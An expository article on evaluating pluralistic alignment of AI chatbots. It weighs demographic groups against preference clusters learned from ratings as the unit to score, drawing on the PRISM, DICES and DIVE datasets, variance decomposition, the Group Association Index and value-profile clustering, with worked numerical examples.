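# Demographic groups or learned preference clusters as the unit for evaluating pluralistic alignment

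## What a pluralistic evaluation measures, and why it must choose whom to score

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make an AI system represent or serve people whose preferences differ, instead of fitting it to one averaged preference. Chatbot developers usually fit to the average. They collect human comparisons of responses, pool them to train a reward model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, and tune the chatbot to produce responses the model scores highly. To test whether the chatbot serves people with different preferences, an evaluator has to choose whose satisfaction to measure separately. Researchers disagree about whom to score. Some score demographic groups, some score clusters of people who rate responses similarly, and some use no groups at all.

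*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that in late 2023 three study participants asked the same language model "Does God exist?" and each got the reply "yes". They rated it on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. One person's rating was 71 and the other two were 17 each, for an average of 35. The average would be the same if all three had rated a bland reply 35, but then a better reply might please everyone. Perhaps no single reply would please the three people in the study.

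Slider noise does not explain much of this. Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which two or more people had rated the same reply to the same prompt, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35.4 points. In 44 cases one person had rated the same reply more than once, and the gap averaged 5.8 points. The second figure probably overstates people's consistency, since they nearly always saw the identical replies side by side, but the gap between different people was about six times as large.

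### Three forms of pluralism

"Serving people who disagree" can mean several things. The usual vocabulary comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, who define three forms:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name borrows from the "Overton window", the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time.
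- A steerably pluralistic model takes a question together with an attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects the attribute.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Residents hold three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. An Overton-pluralistic answer covers all three. A steerable model, told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, reasons coherently from that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, a distributional model picks them at those rates.

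Each form already involves a choice of people. Which views deserve coverage depends on whose support makes a view reasonable. Evidence from people with limited mobility has to settle whether an answer is faithful to them. A distribution always belongs to some population. When Sorensen and colleagues tested whether ordinary alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic, they had to pick reference countries before they could compute anything. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance between model and human distributions rose after alignment training from 0.37 to 0.53 against answers from the United States, and from 0.40 to 0.55 against answers from Japan. They present the result as initial evidence, and the models are now old, but it shows that every such distance depends on the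 population chosen for comparison.

Wu and Bodhwani therefore separate the objective, which specifies what a model should do with disagreement, from the "human reference", which specifies whose judgments define success. In their example, 80% of people in one group choose option A, and 20% do in a second group of equal size. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its pooled prediction matches the humans' 50–50 split perfectly, but its prediction for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

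Researchers disagree over whether a single person can be the reference. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a kind of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani exclude it because predicting one user's preferences well does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Their argument is right about a single user, but it is weaker against an evaluation that scores every individual in a sample and uses all the scores.

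### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation of this kind needs four things:

- the people whose judgments count, usually a panel of raters (a rater is a person who judges model outputs or other texts);
- a partition, meaning a division of all the raters into groups that do not overlap;
- a score for each group, for example the average rating its members gave;
- a rule that combines the group scores into one verdict.

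The unit of evaluation is the set of people for whom the evaluator computes a separate score. It can be a demographic group (raters who reported the same characteristic, such as age or country), a preference cluster (raters whom an algorithm groups by similar ratings), or one individual.

Sorensen and colleagues write most of this down formally under the name "jury-pluralistic benchmark". Each juror *i* assigns a number *j<sub>i</sub>* to a response, and a welfare function combines the *n* numbers:

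$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{\,1-\alpha} + j_2^{\,1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{\,1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The setting α expresses how much the evaluator minds inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the score of the worst-off juror. For the three ratings of "yes" (71, 17 and 17), these settings give 35, about 27, and 17, so the same ratings score differently depending on how much the evaluator cares about the two unhappy jurors.

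This scheme has no groups because it counts each juror individually. But estimating one person's preferences precisely can take a great deal of data, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest pooling people by a salient characteristic, such as nationality. How people are pooled can change the result. Suppose four raters score a system 80, 80, 20 and 20, and each of two age groups contains one rater who gave 80 and one who gave 20. Both groups average 50, so the worst-group score (the score of the group that the system serves least well) is 50. If the same four people are grouped by their ratings instead, the worst-group score falls to 20. An evaluator who reports only the overall average, which is 50 either way, can ignore the choice of groups, but one who cares about the worst-served people cannot.

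The overall score also depends on the rule for combining results. Suppose a system satisfies 90% of a group of 900 people and 50% of a group of 100. Its score is 86% if every person counts equally and 70% if both groups count equally, while its worst-group score is 50%. Wu and Bodhwani hold that none of these rules is correct in every case, and that evaluators should choose one based on what they claim to show.

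Pooling raters can also hide a model's poor fit to a group in a pass-or-fail test. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical test of whether a language model can stand in for a human rater. The test replaces one human rating per item with the model's rating and checks that disagreement within the panel does not rise by more than a set margin, 10% by default. Because the replaced rating is drawn from the whole pool of raters, a model can pass while fitting a smaller group badly. Where the ratings carry group labels and the model ought to suit every group, Omar and colleagues propose running the test separately within each group.

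### Training, conditioning and scoring

Researchers use groups for three different jobs, and it is easy to take a result about one job for a result about another.

A developer can use groups to train a model without reporting how each group fares afterwards. Group Preference Optimization, for instance, learns from feedback sorted by group but doesn't require such reporting.

A developer can also condition a model on a demographic group, so that it answers as members of that group would. This is a form of steerable pluralism, and it may involve further training. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) finds that models aligned to a named group in this way matched the group's opinions better, as intended, though the gains varied from group to group. The models' sycophancy, roughly the habit of telling users what they want to hear, also shifted on inputs unrelated to the alignment task.

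Scoring is the remaining job. Here the groups decide which people get a separate number, whatever went on inside the model. Kirk and colleagues did this in a study of who should choose a chatbot. They repeatedly drew 100 Americans, either from a representative sample or only from its men, its white members or its members aged 45 and over, and let each hundred select the model with the highest average rating. Then they computed how well the selected model pleased various populations. When the hundred were all white, the population at large appeared to do better than under a representative hundred, and non-white participants did worse. An evaluator with only the overall average would have recommended the all-white panel. (The subgroups are small, and people in different groups also talked about different things, so the result could reflect topics as much as tastes.)

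A team can train or condition a model on one unit and score it on another. For example, it can train on preference clusters and score by age group, or condition on nationality and score individuals. When Wu and Bodhwani classified the literature, they counted a paper as evaluating subgroups only if it scored subgroup judgments, and left out papers that used demographics just to condition a model or balance a sample. By that standard, 14 of their 38 classifications concerned subgroups. From here on, the choice between demographic groups and preference clusters refers to which one an evaluation scores.

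### DICES and PRISM

To score people separately, an evaluator needs a rater-linked dataset, which labels each rating with the rater's ID and often their demographics. Much of the evidence on the choice of unit comes from two such datasets.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. The dataset has two parts. For DICES-350, the team recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity, and had every rater judge all 350 conversations. They dropped 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104. For DICES-990, they recruited 173 raters in the United States and India, had each judge only some of the 990 conversations, and later removed 13 raters.

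Some items are quite mild. *SimBench* (2025) reprints a DICES-990 conversation in which two speakers establish that one of them is fine, and the chatbot adds, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to decide whether that was unsafe for any reason.

In DICES-350, each rater answered 16 detailed safety questions per conversation, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". About 60% of the 36,400 overall verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Under this rule, a rater who considers every question carefully will presumably mark more conversations unsafe than one who skims, regardless of their values. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from rater error needs more work. The raters are also less demographically balanced than planned. Of the 104 remaining, 49 belong to Generation Z, and the ethnic groups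 range from 13 people (multiracial) to 25 (white).

The "Does God exist?" case comes from PRISM. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, filled in a survey about themselves and their values, and 1,396 of them then talked with chatbots. PRISM asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Participants wrote their own prompts, and up to four of 21 models answered the opening one. The participant rated each answer and continued the conversation with their favorite model. The sample includes groups matched to the census in Britain and the United States, but overall it leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

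| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 123 recruited, 104 kept | 173 recruited, 13 removed | 1,500 surveyed, 1,396 conversed |
| Items | 350 conversations | 990 conversations | 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated responses |
| Ratings per item | 104 | 60–70 | almost always 1 |
| Judgment | safe, unsafe or unsure | safe, unsafe or unsure | score from 1 to 100 |
| Who wrote the prompts | other people, trying to provoke the chatbot | other people, trying to provoke the chatbot | the raters themselves |

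The row that matters most for choosing the unit is the number of ratings per item. When two DICES-350 raters disagree about a conversation, they are judging the same text, so the difference comes from the raters (or from their attention that day). An evaluator can compare any two people across 350 shared items. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) defines a Group Association Index, which divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders. A value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Both measures of agreement require pairs of people who rated the same item.

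Only 40 of PRISM's 68,371 replies have more than one rater, and many of those 40 answer greetings. If one group of participants gives lower scores, its members may have different tastes, or they may have asked questions that chatbots handle badly. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more about aliens when one of the models is weak on that topic. They also point out that a person who scores everything low may be a hard marker or may come from a community that all the models serve poorly, and that they cannot tell which from their data. Conclusions about groups or clusters in PRISM therefore rely on a statistical model that estimates how people would have rated replies they never saw.

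DICES allows cleaner comparisons than PRISM, but it isn't better for every purpose because its judgments are less realistic. DICES raters judge the safety of a chatbot's response to someone else's provocation, whereas alignment methods mostly train on people's preferences between two answers to their own questions, which PRISM collects.

### Between-group and within-group variance

How much a partition captures of the disagreement among raters has a standard measure. Let group *g* contain a fraction *p<sub>g</sub>* of the raters, with average rating *m<sub>g</sub>* and variance *s<sub>g</sub>²*, and let *m* be the average over everyone. The total variance then splits exactly into two parts:

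$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\sum_g p_g\,(m_g - m)^2}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g p_g\, s_g^2}_{\text{within groups}}$$

The between-group share is the between-groups part of the variance divided by the total variance. If two equal-sized groups rate a reply 3.2 and 2.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each, the overall average is 3.0. Each group's average is 0.2 away from that, so the between-groups part is 0.2² = 0.04. The within-groups part is 1² = 1. The share is therefore 0.04 / 1.04, or about 4%, and the other 96% of the variance is disagreement among members of the same group. If the ratings in each group follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher-rating group rates the reply higher than a random member of the other group only about 61% of the time.

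A low share is good evidence that group membership predicts an individual's rating poorly. It is weaker evidence that the groups do not matter, because the share also depends on group size. The same gap of one standard deviation between two groups' averages produces a share of 20% if the groups are equally large, but about 8% if one of them contains a tenth of the raters.

Chance, by contrast, inflates the between-group share. Even a random partition of *N* raters into *G* groups yields an average share of (*G* − 1)/(*N* − 1). For the five ethnic groups and 104 raters of DICES-350, that is 3.9%, about the same as in the worked example. Averaging over more conversations does not remove this baseline, since the number of raters stays the same. To guard against the same problem in their agreement measures, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters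 and check whether the real labels do better than the shuffled ones. Shares computed from PRISM need even more care, because the total variance also includes differences between prompts and between models, which can make any partition of the people look unimportant.

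## The case for declared demographic groups

Aroyo and colleagues treat the demographics in DICES as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure. On this view, people's experiences vary systematically with their backgrounds and shape what they consider safe. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) take the same position about images in *Whose View of Safety?*. Their DIVE dataset contains ratings of how harmful people find AI-generated pictures, and they use raters' demographics to stand in for lived experience. Few supporters of demographic scoring claim that a person's age or ethnicity directly produces a rating.

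If demographics are only a proxy, a better measure could replace them. The case for demographic groups therefore can't rest entirely on how well they predict ratings, and several arguments for them would hold even if they predicted ratings poorly.

### Commitment, recognition and comparison

An evaluator can fix demographic groups before collecting any ratings. The earlier example of four raters showed that the worst-group score depends on the grouping, so someone who chooses the groups after seeing the ratings can also choose the result. DICES-350 and DIVE set a quota for each combination of characteristics before recruiting raters, which makes it harder to change the groups later to make a method look better.

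Declaring demographic groups in advance only partly prevents evaluators from choosing groups to suit their results. Evaluators can use age, gender and ethnicity singly or cross them, and Rastogi and colleagues publish results for 41 overlapping groups. Someone could still pick the most favourable of the 41 after seeing the results, so evaluators have to name the exact partition beforehand. They could also commit to learned clusters in advance by learning them from one set of ratings, freezing them, and scoring on another set, but demographic groups make prior commitment easy.

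Declared groups also make accountability easier. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot serves women over 45 worse than other users, those women can check the claim against their own experience, and organizations that already speak for them can object on their behalf. People in "cluster 3" don't know they belong to it. Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM partly on the principle that taking part in alignment is a matter of justice, and they hold that participation works only if people are heard as well as asked. People are more likely to be heard if they can identify themselves as a group.

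Unequal treatment has also followed demographic lines. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier work in which bias against African American English passed from raters' labels into software that detects hate speech. To find out whether a new system repeats this bias, an evaluator has to score Black raters separately, even if race predicts individual ratings poorly. Scoring clusters of like-minded raters would not reveal the bias unless cluster membership happened to follow race.

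Declared groups also make it easier to match a sample to the public or reweight it, because governments count people by age, gender and ethnicity but not by preference cluster. If a group makes up 20% of the raters and 10% of the public, halving its members' relative weight roughly corrects the overall score. Matching is still imperfect. Kirk and colleagues found some skew in PRISM's census-matched samples, which have about 300 people each, and corrected only part of it. They also warn that samples this small may differ from the public in unmeasured ways.

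Demographic labels also make it easier to compare datasets. DICES, DIVE and PRISM all record age, gender and ethnicity, so a researcher who finds a gap between men and women in one can look for it in the others. Learned clusters are harder to compare across datasets because their labels mean little apart from the items whose ratings produced them.

### What DIVE found

DIVE gives the most detailed evidence that demographic groups rate differently. Rastogi and colleagues selected 1,000 prompt-image pairs from a public collection in which participants had tried to get unsafe images from innocent-looking prompts. They assembled 637 raters, spread almost evenly across 30 combinations of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. Each rater scored about 50 pairs from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found the pair and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

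Black raters scored harm to themselves at 1.20 on average, and white raters at 0.77. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. The three generations barely differed, at 0.96 or 0.97. After adjusting for the other demographics and for topic, Rastogi and colleagues estimate a 57% chance that a Black rater scores an image higher than a white rater, and a 55% chance that a woman scores it higher than a man, where 50% would mean no difference. These chances fall to 53% and 52% when raters are asked about harm to other people. An evaluation that asks raters to guess general opinion would therefore find smaller group differences than one that asks for their own opinion.

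Average scores show whether one group is stricter than another, but not whether the members of a group agree about which images are bad. To measure that agreement, Rastogi and colleagues use the Group Association Index (GAI) of Prabhakaran and colleagues, which divides agreement within a group by its members' agreement with outsiders. Both agreement measures correct for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The calculation uses the higher of each rater's two scores for an image.

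| Group | Agreement inside | Agreement with outsiders | GAI | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z, Black | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 | yes |
| Millennial, Black | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 | yes |
| South Asian women | 0.286 | 0.248 | 1.15 | no |
| All Black raters | 0.257 | 0.230 | 1.12 | yes |
| Generation X, Black | 0.240 | 0.226 | 1.06 | no |
| All women | 0.253 | 0.243 | 1.04 | no |
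| All men | 0.238 | 0.243 | 0.98 | no |
| All Generation X | 0.233 | 0.242 | 0.97 | no |
| Generation X, East Asian | 0.189 | 0.227 | 0.83 | no |

The last column matters because, with 41 groups tested at the usual 5% threshold, about two should look significant by luck alone. Twelve do, so luck is unlikely to explain all of them, but only three remain significant after a correction for multiple tests, and all three are groups of Black raters. Men and Generation X score just below 1, so their members agree with outsiders about as much as with each other. Women rate more strictly than men on average but are barely more cohesive as a group.

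Even the strongest result is a ratio of two low numbers. Agreement among young Black raters is 0.33, far from 1, so the group is cohesive only by comparison with the others. When choosing images, Rastogi and colleagues also favored pairs on which earlier judges had split. In 53% of DIVE's pairs, between two and four of the six original judgments were "unsafe", compared with about 17% in the collection they drew from. The group differences would probably be smaller on ordinary output, where most people see nothing wrong.

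To see whether such differences would change a safety decision, Rastogi and colleagues simulated small rating panels. They drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and noted when one panel called the image unsafe and the other did not. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images on which the panels disagreed in the same direction at least half the time. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the remaining raters passed. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed.

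These counts are suggestive, but chance probably accounts for part of them. Each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so repeated draws of five mostly select the same people. Six randomly chosen raters would also differ from the rest on some images, and rerunning the simulation with shuffled demographic labels would show how many.

Rastogi and colleagues also asked a small language model to predict the DIVE ratings of each of the 30 demographic combinations. The correlation with the real ratings was 0.02 when the prompt left out demographics and 0.23 when it included them. But only the prompt with demographics explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, and that explanation may account for more of the improvement than the demographics do.

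### How groups use the scale

Two people who both give a 3 may not mean the same thing by it. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, study this with the DIVE ratings. (Their GAI values for men, 0.979, and Generation X, 0.966, therefore come from the same ratings as those in the table and don't confirm them independently.)

They compare each group's scores with a reference that labels every image safe or unsafe. They check whether each step up the group's scale means a higher chance that the reference label is "unsafe", and whether the group generally scores unsafe images higher than safe ones. A group can do well on the second check and badly on the first if, for example, a score of 4 reliably indicates an unsafe image but scores of 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable.

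When the reference was ratings from people trained on safety guidelines, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst at ordering images by level of severity, though they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. As East Asian raters' severity scores rose from 1 to 3, the share of images that the trained raters called unsafe did not consistently rise. When the reference was ratings from all the other untrained raters, Black groups did worst on both measures.

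A low score mostly reflects disagreement with a particular reference, and changing the reference changes which group scores low. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgment may miss harms that historically marginalized groups notice, while the written guidelines may cover them. This explanation fits the results, but the ratings don't test it. The researchers also warn against using their measures to exclude groups who score low.

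A similar pattern appears in a separate dataset of 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. LGBTQ+ raters and raters for whom religion was important agreed less with everyone else about how to rank the comments by toxicity. Raters aged 18 to 24 agreed the most. The comments came from websites where that age group is especially active, so familiarity with the slang is a plausible reason.

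Comparing groups by their average ratings can mislead an evaluator. One group may look badly served because it objects to what the system does, or because its members use the upper end of the scale freely. Only the objection is a reason to change the system. Asking each person which of several responses they prefer largely avoids this problem, since strict and lenient raters can both pick a favorite.

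### Choosing a chatbot on one group's ratings

In PRISM's third case study, each panel of participants selected a chatbot. The study scores chatbots in two ways, either by average rating or by how often each person picked the chatbot in the opening rounds where it appeared.

A panel drawn from a single group tended to pick a chatbot that suited people outside the group less well. Panels of American men, for instance, did worse for the American sample as a whole than representative panels did. Kirk and colleagues compared the two over many draws and found that, for any level of satisfaction, the men's choice was at least as likely as the representative panel's to fall short of it. All these panels had 100 members, so panel size doesn't explain the difference. Smaller panels did have a problem of their own, though, since panels of 10 or 20 were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a poor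 chatbot. The results were similar for choices and ratings, and in the British sample.

Any lopsided panel will probably neglect the people it leaves out. If the panel came from one preference cluster, the people outside it might well lose more than they do under an all-male panel, because people in a cluster rate alike. But developers don't recruit raters by preference cluster. They recruit through particular companies, platforms and countries, and the resulting imbalances are partly demographic, so the study measures the harm from a mistake that developers can actually make.

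As noted earlier, groups may differ in what they ask chatbots about as well as in taste. Kirk and colleagues tested whether identity predicted topics and found 11% of the relationships significant at a level where chance would produce 1%. Older people, for example, talked more about elections and travel. These differences complicate a study of taste, but they may be part of what an evaluation of service is meant to measure. If a chatbot gives poor answers on the subjects older people ask about, it serves them poorly, whatever their tastes.

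The best chatbot in the American sample reached 45% on the choice measure, where it faced at most three rivals at a time. Its share could only be lower against all 20 rivals at once, so by this measure no model was the first choice of more than 45% of that sample. This is good evidence that one model cannot satisfy a whole population, but it does not specifically support evaluating by demographic group, since the figure would be the same if preferences had nothing to do with demographics.

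PRISM's regional rankings are weaker evidence. The open model Mistral 7B ranks seven places higher among participants in Africa than it does overall, and Llama 7B ranks seven places lower in Asia. But shifts of that size could be largely due to chance, because PRISM has only 118 participants in its African category and 60 in its Asian one, and the ten best models were nearly tied in random samples of 100 people.

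### What a 2% share can mean

The usual objection to demographic groups, that they account for very little of the variance in ratings, is weaker than it sounds.

Suppose two groups of equal size have a between-group share of 2%. Set the total variance to 1, so that the standard deviation is also 1. The between-groups part is then 0.02, which puts each group's average √0.02 ≈ 0.14 away from the overall average. The two averages differ by twice that:

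$$\text{gap} = 2\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.28 \text{ standard deviations}$$

The share grows with the square of the gap, so a tiny share can go with a noticeable gap. Doubling the gap would quadruple the share, to 8%.

A difference of 0.28 is too small to reliably identify a person's group from a single rating. If ratings in each group follow a bell curve, a random member of the stricter group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 58% of the time, which is close to DIVE's figure of 57% for Black and white raters.

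Suppose a company counts the harshest 10% of all ratings as complaints. About 12.5% of the stricter group's ratings would count, compared with about 7.5% of the other group's. The stricter group would complain two-thirds more often, even at a share that sounds negligible. The effect is larger in the tail than in the middle, and safety evaluations are mostly about the tail.

People also meet more than one response. Suppose each person rates 100 items and the evaluator compares personal averages. What happens to the gap depends on the other 98% of the variance. If it is noise that varies independently from one item to the next, averaging shrinks its variance to 0.98/100 and leaves the group gap alone. Measured against the remaining spread inside each group, the gap becomes

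$$\frac{0.28}{\sqrt{0.98/100}} \approx 2.9 \text{ standard deviations}$$

A random member of the stricter group would then have the higher personal average about 98% of the time. But if the variation within each group comes from stable personal strictness, with some people rating everything high and others rating everything low, averaging doesn't reduce it. The gap stays at 0.28 (0.29 relative to the spread within a group), and the groups overlap as much after 100 items as after one.

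Real ratings presumably lie between these extremes. Kirk and colleagues found that people rate the same reply fairly consistently, but that doesn't establish whether someone who is strict about one reply is strict about the next. DICES-350 is better suited to that question because every rater judged all 350 conversations. Both calculations also assume that the same group is stricter on every item. If one group objects more to violence and the other more to stereotypes, the differences can cancel in an overall average and appear only when the evaluator scores each kind of content separately.

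A small share therefore doesn't rule out that a system generates many more complaints from one group than from another.

### Inside the groups

A more serious problem is that a group's score hides disagreement within the group. Mishra and colleagues print all 35 ratings of an image that a model made for the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory". The 18 women average 2.8 and the 17 men 2.1, so gender matters here. But the women's scores range from 1 to 4 and the men's from 0 to 4. A developer who adjusted the system to suit women as a group on this image would be wrong about many of them.

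Combining characteristics such as ethnicity and age helps somewhat. The GAI for all Black raters is 1.12, but in the table it is 1.38 for young Black raters and 1.06 for Black raters in Generation X. Scoring by ethnicity alone would hide that difference, and scoring by age alone would hide nearly all of it, since the GAI for Generation Z as a whole is 1.04.

Narrow demographic groups contain few raters. DIVE's 30 demographic combinations began with 23 to 25 recruits each, and each person rated only a fraction of the images. Each image therefore has about one rating per combination, so a score for young Black women on one image is one woman's opinion. Even a broader group can be small: the most common score among East Asian women for the stubbed toe is 4, and it comes from three of four people. Combining ratings across many images gives steadier numbers but loses the detail that made the narrow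 groups attractive.

Researchers also have to choose the categories. PRISM let people describe their own ethnicity, and its 1,500 participants gave 264 distinct answers, which Kirk and colleagues sorted into a handful of categories. In the simplest version of this grouping, "Other" combines 14 Middle Eastern or Arab participants, 8 Indigenous participants and 17 whose answers fitted nowhere else. DIVE counts Middle Eastern raters as East Asian and Southeast Asian raters as South Asian. A person of Lebanese descent could therefore be East Asian in DIVE and "Other" in PRISM, which weakens the claim that demographic scores transfer well between datasets.

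Findings from one dataset don't always hold in another, either. In DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues found the most agreement among Latine raters by one measure and among white raters by two others. In DIVE, Latinx raters have a GAI of 0.99 and Black raters stand out. These results don't contradict each other, because the datasets use different tasks (conversations in DICES-350, images in DIVE) and different measures, but an evaluator can't assume that a group that stood apart in one dataset will do so in the next. A dataset may also leave out an important characteristic. Religion and sexuality were among the strongest influences on ratings in the toxicity dataset, but neither DICES-350 nor DIVE groups its raters by them.

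It is still unclear why the groups differ. If demographics stand in for experience, members of a distinctive group should often give distinctive reasons. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, had a language model summarize the comments that women of three ethnic groups left on DIVE's images. White women mentioned a wider range of stereotypes, including ones about professions. The summaries for Black and East Asian women showed no notable difference in reasoning. Only about 8% of ratings came with a comment, so this is weak evidence either way. Prabhakaran and colleagues leave the causes of group disagreement to further research and name individual moral values as one candidate. If moral values are the main cause, scoring by ethnicity captures only the moral disagreement that follows ethnic lines.

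## The case for clusters learned from ratings

An evaluator who wants to know whether a system serves people with different preferences can group them by those preferences. Demographic groups reflect these only indirectly and, as the example of four raters showed, can hide dissatisfied people whom grouping by ratings would reveal.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, add an ethical argument that it may be more justifiable to represent people by values they endorse than by a group they never chose to join. People can choose their values, at least partly, by reflecting on them and keeping or revising them, but they don't choose the country they are born in or the economic opportunities they grow up with. The argument draws on luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unfair for people to be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose.

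This argument is stronger for representing people than for checking how a system treats them. If unchosen disadvantages are the unfair ones, an evaluator has a special reason to find out whether a chatbot serves people worse because of where they were born. Sorensen and colleagues accept that demographics remain important for finding such disparities. A rating also may not reflect values the rater endorses, since someone may mark a reply down out of a prejudice they would disown on reflection. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people read and edit the values that a model infers from their ratings. They compare this to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting one's principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Forming clusters from ratings alone skips that step, so the ethical argument only partly supports it.

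### From ratings to clusters

A person's past ratings help predict their next one. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave text classifiers learned numerical representations of each rater and of that rater's past labels. This improved predictions of individual labels on six of eight datasets. Raters who labeled alike tended to have similar representations, but the numbers don't show what those raters have in common.

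Sorensen and colleagues describe raters in words instead. Their value profiles are short texts that list the values a rater seems to hold, such as "Sensitivity to potential harm, even if unintentional". They turn the profiles into clusters as follows:

1. They split each rater's ratings at random into "fit" ratings, from which the method learns about the person, and held-out ratings for testing. Each part contains at least two ratings.
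2. A language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro in the best version) reads a rater's fit ratings and writes a list of values and beliefs the person may hold. The researchers draw 100 of these profiles at random as candidates.
3. A second language model, which they have trained to predict ratings from profiles, estimates how someone with each candidate profile would rate each item. For the 990 conversations of DICES-990, that makes 99,000 predictions.
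4. For every rater and every candidate profile, they compute a loss, which is low when the profile predicts the rater's fit ratings well.
5. They search for the two, four or eight profiles that give the lowest total loss when each rater goes to the best-fitting one. The search replaces one profile at a time until no replacement helps.
6. A new rater joins the cluster whose profile best predicts that person's fit ratings.

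In symbols, let *p*(*y<sub>ij</sub>* | *x<sub>j</sub>*, *v<sub>k</sub>*) be the probability that the model gives to rater *i*'s actual rating of item *j* under profile *k*. The loss of assigning rater *i* to profile *k* is

$$L(i,k) = -\sum_{j} \ln p(y_{ij} \mid x_j, v_k)$$

and the search looks for the set of profiles *C* that minimizes the sum, over all raters, of each rater's lowest loss within *C*.

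Suppose a rater called three conversations unsafe, safe and unsafe. If the model gives those answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 under one profile, the loss is about 1.09. If it gives them 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4 under another, the loss is about 2.23, so the rater belongs with the first profile.

The fifth step can discard a profile that suits everyone moderately well. Imagine four raters and three candidates with these losses:

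| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Profile B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Profile C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

If the evaluator can keep only one profile, the best choice is C, the compromise. With two profiles, A and B together bring the total down to 4, while C paired with either gives 7. The method therefore keeps A and B, which separates the two camps that C had blended.

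The raters don't need to have judged any of the same items. Methods that compare people's ratings directly need a lot of overlap, which PRISM lacks. Here the second model makes up for the missing overlap by predicting how each kind of person would rate items that a given rater never saw. The clusters are therefore only as good as those predictions.

### Usable information

Sorensen and colleagues compare clusters with demographics by measuring usable information, which is how much the loss on held-out ratings drops when a model receives information about the rater.

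$$\text{usable information} = \text{loss without rater information} - \text{loss with it}$$

One model predicts ratings from the item alone, and another also uses the rater's demographics, past ratings, profile or cluster. Both are tested on raters who took no part in the training. The loss is now averaged per rating and measured in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. The result is the reduction in loss from the extra information, and it can be slightly negative if that information worsens predictions more than it improves them.

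On DICES-990, the model's loss was 0.668 with no information about the rater and 0.563 with up to 16 of the rater's past ratings, so those ratings provided 0.105 nats of usable information. This means the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice rose from about 51% to about 57%.

The study covers six datasets. Besides DICES-990 and PRISM, they are OpinionQA (an American opinion survey), Hatespeech-Kumar (judgments of hateful comments), ValuePrism (moral judgments) and Habermas (British political opinions). In ValuePrism, each "rater" is a particular value, right or duty, so its results concern moral principles more than people. The table gives usable information in nats:

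| Dataset | Past ratings | Own profile | All demographics | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 8 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.128 | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.121 |
| DICES-990 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.098 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.003 | −0.004 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| ValuePrism | 0.305 | 0.286 | none recorded | −0.001 | 0.060 | 0.071 |
| Habermas | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.016 | −0.002 | −0.008 | −0.006 |
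| PRISM | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

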